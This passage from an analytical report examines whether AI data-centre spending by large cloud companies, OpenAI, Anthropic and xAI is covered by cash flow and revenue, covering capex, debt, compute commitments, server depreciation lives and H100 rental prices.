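At that rate, capex rises from half of operating cash flow to all of it in just over two years. Epoch AI's trend lines for capex and operating cash flow cross around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moves the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about one quarter, because Amazon collects a lot of its cash at the end of the year. Epoch AI presents the crossing as an extrapolation and does not model the extra cash AI might bring in.

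The companies' results suggest that capital spending overtook cash from operations on schedule. The four largest companies' free cash flow over the previous 12 months fell from $150.6 billion to $62.4 billion in a single quarter, according to Fitzgerald. The total fell by $88 billion because the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025, when free cash flow was about $62 billion. Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 must therefore have been about -$26 billion. Oracle's was -$5.4 billion in its nearest quarter, June to August, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

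Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Its trends showed Alphabet's capex overtaking its cash flow around the start of 2027, and Meta's doing so in the third quarter of 2027. But Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative in the second and third quarters of 2026, at −$5.9 billion and −$9.1 billion, and Meta's turned negative in the third. Alphabet's third quarter also included a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking TPU systems for sale, so capex was not the only cause. Microsoft's free cash flow was still positive, and the company expected it to stay positive through its financial year to June 2027.

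Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results and Amazon's fell roughly 7% in late trading, while Microsoft's rose about 4%, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet and Amazon had also missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, so capital spending explains only part of those falls.

The gap is likely to widen. Analysts expected the five companies' annual capex to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by $340 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). That is $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

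These companies can report a profit even when their free cash flow is negative. If a company pays $60 billion for servers with a useful life of six years, its cash falls by $60 billion at once, but its profit falls by $10 billion a year. Amazon reported its highest ever operating margin, 13.9%, for the third quarter of 2026, while its free cash flow over the 12 months to the end of that quarter was −$42.4 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

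### How the builders finance the gap

Most of the outside money is debt. FactSet found that the increase in the five companies' debt equalled 9% of capex in their 2024 financial years and 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026. Capex in those 12 months was about $490 billion, so the companies added roughly $157 billion of debt, bringing their total to around $700 billion. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025.

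Four of the five can easily afford this debt. Their total borrowing is at most about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and they hold large cash reserves. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings. It borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion from shares in the year to May 2026. In July, the rating agency S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

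Builders are also selling shares again. Oracle sold another $20 billion of shares between June and August 2026, and Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion sale in June. About $40 billion of Alphabet's sale is mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, which leaves $44.75 billion for general purposes such as AI capex. Alphabet had already freed cash for building by cutting its share buybacks from $62 billion in 2024 to $46 billion in 2025.

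Customers provide some of the money by paying early. Oracle reported $23 billion of operating cash flow for June to August 2026 on revenue of $19.3 billion. A company cannot normally collect more cash from its operations than its revenue, so most of the increase in cash flow probably came from customers' advance payments. Without them, Oracle's free cash flow would have been much lower than the reported −$5 billion.

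Leases shift the cost into later years. According to FactSet, the five companies have about $820 billion of lease commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets. Alphabet separately reports $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for 2026. Capex does not yet include either amount.

### AI revenue at the builders

Only two of the five builders give a dollar figure for AI revenue. Microsoft's annualised AI revenue, as known in May 2026, was $37 billion, according to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*. Amazon put its AI revenue above $25 billion in the second quarter. The two figures add up to about $62 billion, or 16% of the $390 billion the two companies plan to spend on capex in 2026.

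*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* gives a lower ratio for the whole group, 9.2%, by dividing $63.2 billion of AI revenue by $690 billion of capex. But about $22 billion of that revenue belongs to other companies, including Palantir, IBM, Alibaba and Baidu, whose capex is not in the $690 billion. Counting only the revenue from Microsoft and AWS, which is $41 billion after deductions for overlapping sales, would make the ratio 6%.

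Both ratios understate what the builders earn from AI. They include capex from Alphabet, Meta and Oracle but none of their AI revenue, because these companies publish no comparable figure for it. Meta uses its data centres largely to choose content and sell advertising, so any gain appears as advertising revenue. The ratios also don't spread the capex over the equipment's useful life.

Cloud revenue includes ordinary work as well as AI, so it gives an upper limit on what the builders earn by renting out computing for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google Cloud more than doubled. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% to $7.4 billion in the company's closest matching quarter. At AWS, the largest cloud company, AI accounted for about 15% of revenue in the second quarter.

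### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

The builders' order backlogs are much larger than their AI revenue, and a few customers account for much of them. A backlog is the value of signed contracts for services that a company has yet to deliver. Oracle's backlog reached $638 billion in May 2026, more than nine times its annual revenue, and Parameter reports that over half came from one agreement with OpenAI. AWS's managers said on Amazon's October earnings call that it had a backlog of $578 billion, which is about three years of revenue at its current rate.

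OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the cloud order books at Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft in spring 2026, according to a Financial Times article that a reader quoted on IEEE ComSoc's site. The builders can collect that money only if the two developers can pay, which depends on the developers' sales and investors.

The two developers' share of current revenue is less certain. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* deducts $11 billion, or about 30%, from Microsoft's $37 billion for overlap with OpenAI. It deducts another $7 billion for Anthropic's overlap with AWS and Google, but calls that amount its own assumption.

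Builders also profit from their stakes in these customers. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Amazon reported $53 billion of income from outside their main businesses, including $49 billion from stakes in private companies, according to figures quoted on the same IEEE ComSoc page. That was nearly 60% of the two companies' income for the quarter. Such gains mostly reflect higher valuations, so they provide no cash for data centres until a builder sells its shares.

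### Counting the same dollar twice

The overlap between developers' and cloud companies' revenue grows when one cloud company rents capacity from another. If a business pays OpenAI $100, OpenAI pays Microsoft $60 for computing and Microsoft pays CoreWeave $30 for some of the capacity, the three companies report revenue of $190. Subtracting what each company pays to the next brings the total back to the customer's $100:

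(100 − 60) + (60 − 30) + 30 = 100

Microsoft accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue of about $5.1 billion, leaving about $1.7 billion from all other customers.

In May 2026, *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* used annualised revenue of $37 billion for Microsoft's AI business, $15 billion for AWS's, $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic, which add up to $96 billion. An estimated $18 billion of that is counted twice. Removing it leaves $78 billion, so the simple sum is 23% too high.

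Some of the builders' AI revenue comes from AI developers' investors, which further complicates the calculation. If customers pay a developer $100 and it spends $130 on computing, the builders report $130 of AI revenue, $30 of which came from the developer's investors. Some of those investors are builders themselves. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by June 2025, and any of that money OpenAI spent on Azure returned to Microsoft as revenue.

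The whole industry's capex should therefore be compared with the developers' revenue from customers plus the builders' AI revenue from everyone except the developers. Where a builder resells a developer's models, the sale should be counted only once.

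## How does the cost of computing compare with revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI?

Anthropic spent $1.60 on computing for each dollar of revenue in 2025, but 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's bill from Microsoft alone was about $1.30 per dollar of revenue in 2025, and no comparable figure exists for 2026. The data centres OpenAI used cost about $4 to build for each dollar of its annualised revenue, a ratio that changed little from 2023 to 2025.

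All amounts in the table are per dollar of revenue. Several are estimates, explained below.

| Developer and period | Computing bill | Construction cost of capacity in use | Compute commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | | $4.00 | |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.70 | $4.00 | |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.30 | $3.80 | |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | | | over $6 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $6.40 | | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.60 | | |
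| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $0.58 | $1.20–2.10 | $13 |
| xAI, 2025 | up to $3.00 | $12.50 | |

Comparing a developer's computing bill with its revenue for the same period shows whether sales cover computing, including research on models not yet on sale. The bill leaves out staff and marketing, so a developer that spends less than $1 on computing for each $1 of revenue is not necessarily profitable.

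Dividing construction cost by yearly revenue shows how much capital someone, usually a cloud company, has tied up per dollar of sales. This ratio doesn't depend on the prices a developer negotiated, but it compares a one-time cost with revenue that can recur every year.

A developer's computing commitments show how much growth it is counting on. Comparing them with annual revenue means comparing up to 20 years of payments with one year of revenue, and the developer can cancel some of the commitments.

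### OpenAI's computing bill

Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts public in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while its costs rose from $12.48 billion to $34 billion.

The accounts do not list computing separately, but they do show how much OpenAI paid Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, under each heading.

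| Cost in 2025 | Total | Charged by Microsoft | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.18bn | $10.59bn | $8.59bn |
| Cost of revenue | $7.50bn | $6.05bn | $1.45bn |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73bn | $0.53bn | $5.20bn |
| General and administrative | $1.57bn | $0.04bn | $1.53bn |
| Total | $34.0bn | $17.2bn | $16.8bn |

Microsoft's charges to OpenAI for research and cost of revenue total $16.6 billion, or $1.27 per dollar of revenue. This is the best available estimate of the computing bill. It may be too low because OpenAI also rented computing from other companies, and those payments are mixed with researchers' pay in the last column. It may be too high because Microsoft is entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue, which may be counted under cost of revenue. If that share was 20%, it came to $2.6 billion, and the bill for computing from Microsoft was $14 billion,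 or $1.07 per dollar of revenue. The upper limit for the whole computing bill is $2.04 per dollar of revenue, which assumes that all research spending and all cost of revenue went on computing.

For 2024 the upper limit is $2.83 per dollar of revenue. If Microsoft's charges made up the same share of research spending and of cost of revenue in 2024 as in 2025, they came to about $6.4 billion, or $1.74 per dollar of revenue. The audited figures, which don't depend on that assumption, also fell relative to revenue from 2024 to 2025. Research spending dropped from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue, and cost of revenue from 72 cents to 57 cents.

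Cost of revenue is mostly the cost of running finished models for users. TechSpot, a technology news site, attributes the rise in this cost to growing use. The research company Sacra puts the cost of running OpenAI's models at $8.4 billion in 2025, more than the whole audited cost of revenue. OpenAI may record part of the cost of serving free users elsewhere, since $527 million of Microsoft's charges were for sales and marketing. By either figure, revenue covered the cost of running the models in 2025, and the losses came from research, marketing and other spending.

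OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $2.10 per dollar of revenue, compared with $2.60 in 2025 and $3.37 in 2024. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because adjusted losses usually leave out some costs, such as shares given to employees. The first column of the table can't include this quarter because there is no separate figure for computing costs.

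### Revenue per gigawatt at OpenAI

OpenAI's finance chief has published the company's computing capacity next to its annualised revenue. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion for 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion for 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion for 2025. At roughly $40 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the 2025 figures work out as follows:

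revenue per gigawatt: $20 billion ÷ 1.9 = $10.5 billion

construction cost: 1.9 × $40 billion = $76 billion

construction cost per dollar of annualised revenue: $76 billion ÷ $20 billion = $3.80

| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Construction cost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2bn | $10.0bn | $4.00 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6bn | $10.0bn | $4.00 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | $20bn | $10.5bn | $3.80 |

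The small rise in revenue per gigawatt in 2025 could be due to rounding. The 2023 capacity, rounded to 0.2 gigawatts, could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, so revenue per gigawatt that year could have been between $8 billion and $13 billion. The 2024 and 2025 figures are more precise, and they differ by only 5%. Capacity and revenue both grew about tenfold in two years, and these figures don't show that either grew faster than the other.

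The ratio of construction cost to revenue is less certain than its trend, partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts are IT power or facility power. Based on the range of published estimates, construction cost in 2025 was $3.50–4.70 per dollar of revenue if they are IT power, and $2.90–3.90 if they are facility power.

Annualised revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company earned over the year. OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was a third less than its annualised revenue of $20 billion. Dividing the audited figure by year-end capacity of 1.9 gigawatts gives $6.9 billion per gigawatt, but this is too low because OpenAI did not have that capacity all year. If capacity grew steadily from 0.6 gigawatts, it averaged 1.25 gigawatts, and audited revenue was $10.5 billion per gigawatt. The same calculation for 2024 gives $9.3 billion. Both results support Friar's figures.

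As OpenAI moved to newer chips, its revenue per gigawatt stayed flat, but its revenue per unit of computing fell. A gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips does about 76% more calculations than a gigawatt of H100s. OpenAI needed more computing for each dollar of revenue because it either cut prices, served more free users or did more research. The capital needed for each dollar of revenue stayed the same because newer chips cost about as much per gigawatt as older ones.

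OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue rose together, but this does not show that extra capacity produces extra revenue. OpenAI may have rented more capacity because it had more customers, and it could rent much more than its revenue would cover because investors paid the difference.

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). At the 2025 figure of $10.5 billion per gigawatt, that would correspond to 4.8 gigawatts. Revenue per gigawatt has risen since 2025 if OpenAI is using less than that, but has probably fallen if new sites have opened while revenue stood still.

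### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Anthropic's accounts, unlike OpenAI's, have a separate line for computing and infrastructure.

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from a draft that Reuters saw, as reported by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The half-year figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, revenue comes from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and the computing cost comes from Sacra. Figures for the remaining quarters come from subtracting one period from another.

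| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.4bn | about $2.4bn | $6.40 |
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | $2.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $1.48 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0bn | $2.9bn | $1.44 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $0.72 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $0.48 |
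| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $0.58 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew twelvefold while computing costs grew almost fivefold. Those costs include research as well as running models for customers, so the margin on each sale must be higher than the last column suggests.

Anthropic's ratio worsened in the third quarter because the company ran short of capacity. It spent $5.0 billion, half of its computing bill for the quarter, under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. If they cost twice as much, the same computing under multi-year contracts would have cost $2.5 billion less, and the ratio would have been 43 cents per dollar of revenue.

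Much of that $5.0 billion may have gone to SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but this is a poor measure of computing costs because $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment to financing agreements.

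Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half, because cloud companies were buying the machines. Capital expenditure is therefore not a useful measure of what Anthropic's computing cost to build.

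None of these reports gives Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts, but OpenAI's computing costs give a rough estimate of it. OpenAI paid Microsoft $16.6 billion in 2025 for an average of about 1.25 gigawatts, or $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, $39.5 billion at an annual rate, would cover about 3 gigawatts. Its annualised revenue of $67.8 billion would then be about $23 billion per gigawatt, more than double OpenAI's 2025 figure, and construction cost would be about $1.80 per dollar of revenue.

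The true capacity could easily be 2 or 3.5 gigawatts, which would put construction cost at $1.20 or $2.10 per dollar of revenue. The lower figures are more likely if short-term computing was very expensive. These figures and OpenAI's are also a year apart, and the two companies measure revenue differently.

### Why reports put Anthropic's commitments at $441 billion and $800 billion

Tully added up seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of that value, $441 billion, was non-cancellable. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion, but that figure includes nearly everything Anthropic has agreed to or expects to buy.

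The amounts in Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, suggest how the larger figure arises:

- $417 billion for computing that starts in 2026 or 2027
- $125–150 billion for further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031
- $125.2 billion of lease payments for Anthropic Direct, a plan to use dedicated data centres instead of renting through a cloud company
- up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX through 2029

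If none of these overlap, they add up to $788–813 billion. Forlini's headline figure of $567 billion covers only the first two.

The earlier draft of the prospectus shows why the difference matters. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists Anthropic's commitments by partner.

| Partner | Commitment in the draft | Can Anthropic get out? |
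|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2bn | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1bn, to July 2033 | No; it must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | $110bn, to April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
| xAI | up to $84.5bn, to 2029 | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn, to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | over $20bn | Not reported |

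The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $414 billion, or 80% of the draft's $518 billion total. Under the xAI agreements, Anthropic can give up its SpaceX computing within months if demand is lower than expected, but it can give up little of its other computing.

The official total is now higher than either figure. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in its first amendment and $900.9 billion in its next, on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The latter total is 13 times annualised revenue in the third quarter and 26 times the revenue of the previous 12 months. These multiples depend as much on the length of the contracts as on the risk. A company that signed the same yearly payments for ten years instead of five would double its multiple without using more computing per year.

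The payment schedule is more informative. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than its annualised revenue and 1.8 times its annualised computing bill. It expects to incur another $381 billion by the end of 2030, which averages $117 billion a year:

$451.6 billion − $70.7 billion = $380.9 billion

$380.9 billion ÷ 3.25 years = $117 billion a year

To keep spending 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year over that period, three times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Any further computing orders would raise that figure. Williams (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

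Recent growth makes that look achievable, since revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. But quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and many of the largest customers have no long-term contract. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the fixed payments could squeeze margins if demand slows.

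Anthropic has some protection against the risk of buying more computing than it can pay for. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, almost twice its commitments for the next 12 months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth. He also said that a company with too little computing risks losing customers to its competitors. Anthropic did run short in the third quarter, and had to pay extra for capacity at short notice.

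Anthropic Direct may also make Anthropic's computing costs harder to determine. Forlini reports that the $125.2 billion of lease payments excludes interest. If Anthropic treats the agreements as finance leases, it will record the interest separately from its operating costs, so its reported computing costs will understate what the machines cost.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to add up, because no public prospectus lists them. Its contract with Oracle, which made up over half of Oracle's backlog in May 2026, is worth at least $319 billion. That is more than six times OpenAI's annualised revenue in November. Including OpenAI's agreements with other suppliers would raise the ratio.

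### xAI owns its data centres

xAI builds most of its own capacity, so its accounts show construction spending that OpenAI and Anthropic leave to others. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and filed for its own listing in May. Its AI segment combines xAI with the social network X.

The segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion, according to the marketing company Digital Applied (2026). It therefore spent about $4 on construction and equipment for every dollar of revenue. Morningstar's article *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that spending then accelerated, reaching $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

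A company that owns its computers records electricity, maintenance and depreciation (the yearly share of what the machines cost) instead of rent like Anthropic's. The segment's total operating costs were $9.6 billion, or $3 per dollar of revenue. Its computing cost must be lower, because that total also includes staff and the cost of running X.

xAI had 1.0 gigawatt of computing deployed, according to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney. That puts 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion per gigawatt, less than a third of OpenAI's ratio. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the capacity would have cost $12.50 to build for each dollar of revenue. Reported spending gives a lower figure. Capex for 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 adds up to $20.4 billion, or $6.40 per dollar, but this leaves out anything xAI bought in 2024 and any equipment it leases.

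Both figures probably make xAI's models appear to earn more than they do, because some of the revenue comes from advertising on X. But they also compare a year's sales with capacity that xAI had only just finished. New data centres always look unproductive at first, and this affects xAI more than OpenAI because xAI built so much relative to its sales.

xAI's contract to rent computing capacity to Anthropic is worth $15 billion a year at the original rate of $1.25 billion a month, nearly five times the segment's 2025 revenue. Adding it would raise revenue to about $18 billion per gigawatt and reduce construction cost to $2.20 per dollar of revenue. But most of that revenue would be rent, which is a computing cost that Anthropic has to recover from its own customers. The income is also less secure than it would be under a long lease because, as The Decoder reports, either side can cancel at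 90 days' notice.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* makes this business look far more profitable than it can be. It cites an early draft of the filing in which the first two computing clusters at Colossus II, xAI's newer site in Memphis, cost $2.7 million per megawatt to build. Comparing that cost with Anthropic's rent, the article calculates that SpaceX recovers its investment in under a month.

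The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. The article calls it a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which implies a benchmark of about $11 million, close to the average cost of a data centre without computers. The payback calculation implies a capacity of about 500 megawatts. At $40 million per megawatt, that would cost $20 billion, which the rent would cover in 16 months, before electricity and other running costs. That is still fast, but the true payback would be longer because the rent also pays for machines at the original Colossus site.

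### Gross and net revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use a Claude model and Amazon keeps $25, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $25 of costs under gross reporting. Under net reporting, it records $75 of revenue. Profit is the same either way, but every ratio that uses revenue changes.

Accounting rules limit a company's choice over how much revenue to report from sales involving a partner. The company reports the full price if it controls the service before it reaches the customer, but only its own share if it just supplies the partner. Two developers with differently worded contracts can therefore report different revenue for similar sales.

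News reports in September 2026 put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. According to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), OpenAI's own measure was about $50 billion, and the higher figure had been adjusted to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does.

Under the companies' own reporting methods, Anthropic had $67.8 billion of annualised revenue in the third quarter and OpenAI had $50 billion. If partners' sales are counted in full for both companies, their revenues were about level.

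The choice probably mattered much less in 2025. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, paid OpenAI $303 million that year, about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. Even if that was a fifth of what Microsoft's customers paid, gross reporting would have added $1.2 billion to OpenAI's $13.07 billion. The comparison of computing bills for 2025, $1.30 for each dollar of revenue at OpenAI and $1.60 at Anthropic, is therefore more reliable than any comparison for 2026.

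Converting Anthropic's 2026 revenue to OpenAI's basis requires knowing the share of sales that go through partners and the cut the partners keep. If partners handled 40% of sales and kept 25% of that money, third-quarter revenue would fall from $17.0 billion to $15.3 billion, and computing would cost 65 cents per dollar of revenue instead of 58.

For OpenAI, the effect on revenue per gigawatt is larger. Using revenue of $70 billion instead of $50 billion would raise the ratio by 40% without any change in customers, prices or capacity. Some of the extra revenue may come from models running on a partner's own machines, which OpenAI would not count in its gigawatts. A series that starts with Friar's figures for 2023 to 2025 should therefore continue with the $50 billion figure.

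## How much revenue would the spending have to earn?

A data centre that costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power has to earn about $8.5 billion per gigawatt each year to pay for itself, or 22 cents a year for each dollar of construction cost. Most centres will run for five years or more, so one year's revenue does not have to cover one year's capital spending.

### From construction cost to annual cost

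The capital recovery factor converts a one-time cost into equal yearly payments that return the money, with interest, over the asset's life:

capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the useful life in years. Epoch AI sets r at the average cost of capital for computer-services companies and gets factors of 0.24 for hardware and 0.13 for the facility. A 9% return, with useful lives of 5.5 years for hardware and 14 years for the facility, reproduces both factors. If investors required no return, the hardware factor would be 1 ÷ 5.5 = 0.18, so the return adds about a third to the yearly cost of the hardware.

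Applying these factors to Epoch AI's construction costs gives the annual cost of one gigawatt of IT power:

hardware: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion

facility: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion

electricity: 1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.6 billion

The electricity line is based on an assumed average draw of 71% of the computers' rated power, PUE of 1.14 and price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The three lines add up to $8.4 billion. Maintenance, staff, taxes, water and land bring the total to about $8.5 billion.

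Electricity makes up only 7% of the total, so doubling its price would add $0.6 billion a year. Bernstein reaches a similar conclusion with a much higher price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to Eastmoney, Bernstein estimates the power bill at $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt of facility power, compared with $6.6 billion of depreciation for a Rubin site. Bernstein gets the $6.6 billion by dividing the site's full $39.5 billion cost by six years. This writes off the building too quickly but allows for no return on capital. With Epoch AI's factors, the same site's capital cost is $8.1 billion a year.

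The annual cost depends far more on how long the hardware lasts than on the price of power. Epoch AI puts it at about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The table shows the cost for lifespans in between, assuming a 9% return.

| Hardware life | Annual cost per gigawatt of IT power | Per dollar of construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $12.5bn | 33 cents |
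| 4 years | $10.3bn | 27 cents |
| 5 years | $8.9bn | 23 cents |
| 6 years | $8.1bn | 21 cents |
| 7 years | $7.4bn | 20 cents |

Overestimating the useful life costs more than underestimating it. If a builder expects six years and gets three, its costs rise by $4.4 billion a year, but if it gets seven, they fall by only $0.7 billion.

### How long the builders say their servers last

Alphabet spreads the cost of servers and networking over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five and Microsoft over two to six, according to Eastmoney. CoreWeave uses six. Amazon, Google and Microsoft lengthened this period from three or four years in 2017 to six by 2024, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site.

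Companies report higher profits when they assume their equipment will last longer. Alphabet raised its 2023 earnings guidance by $3 billion after extending the assumed life of its equipment by a year or two, according to engineer David Rosenthal's DSHR's Blog (2026). Depreciation begins only when a data centre starts operating, so today's profits do not yet reflect much of the cost of recent construction.

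Amazon has partly reversed course. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the company took a $920 million charge in late 2024 to retire some equipment early, then cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five. Amazon expected the shorter life to reduce its 2025 operating income by $700 million, and cited the pace of AI development as a reason.

These accounting lives matter here as the builders' own forecasts of how long the machines will earn money.

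### The case for shorter lives

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, estimates that the largest cloud companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, overstating their earnings by more than 20%. Rosenthal makes a similar case in *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), starting with bitcoin miners, who wrote off their machines over five years although more efficient models made them uneconomic after about 16 months. He also cites *The Economist*, which calculated that three-year lives for AI servers could take $780 billion off the value of the biggest spenders.

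Nvidia answers that old chips find new uses. A chip might train models for a year or two, then run finished models, then do other scientific computing. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University's technology-policy centre, argues that demand for used chips is too weak to support five- or six-year lives. Most businesses rent AI from cloud companies and have no use for second-hand chips, he says, and the companies that could house old chips are mostly the ones selling them. Nvidia also releases a better generation almost every year, so each batch of used chips goes on sale before buyers have taken up the last.

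Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same point as the critics. Dubach quotes him as saying that once Blackwell was shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away," referring to the H100's generation of chips.

### The reply from chips still in use

Customers have not behaved that way so far. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that six-year-old A100s were still running at full utilisation, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had not retired its A100 servers, according to Bloomberg News' *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says* (2026). A GPU cloud operator quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* says his company still uses GPUs it has fully written off.

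This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an owner keeps a chip running as long as it earns more than its running costs, even if it will never repay its purchase price. Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* makes this distinction and puts the productive life of an H100 closer to three years. Rental prices are more useful evidence because they can show how much an old chip earns.

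The table gives H100 rents over the past year. The last column shows the money left each year to pay for the hardware, assuming customers rent the chip 80% of the time. It deducts about $3,400 a year for electricity and a share of the building, based on Epoch AI's figures. Hardware that cost $42,000 per H100 needs about $10,100 a year to pay for itself over 5.5 years.

| Date | Rent per hour | Type of price | Left for hardware, per year |
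|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | $8,500 |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | $11,300 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | $13,100 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals | $15,800 |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised prices | $21,300 |

Only the October 2025 low fell short. The calculation leaves out staff and sales costs, so real margins are thinner. The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, via the rental-data compilation *gpu depreciation*, and the December price comes from CITP. Both October 2026 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

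The different measures can't be combined into a single price series because, as a16z's *Charts of the Week* notes, rents depend on how many chips a customer wants, when and for how long. But the two contract prices are comparable, and they rose by 38% in five months.

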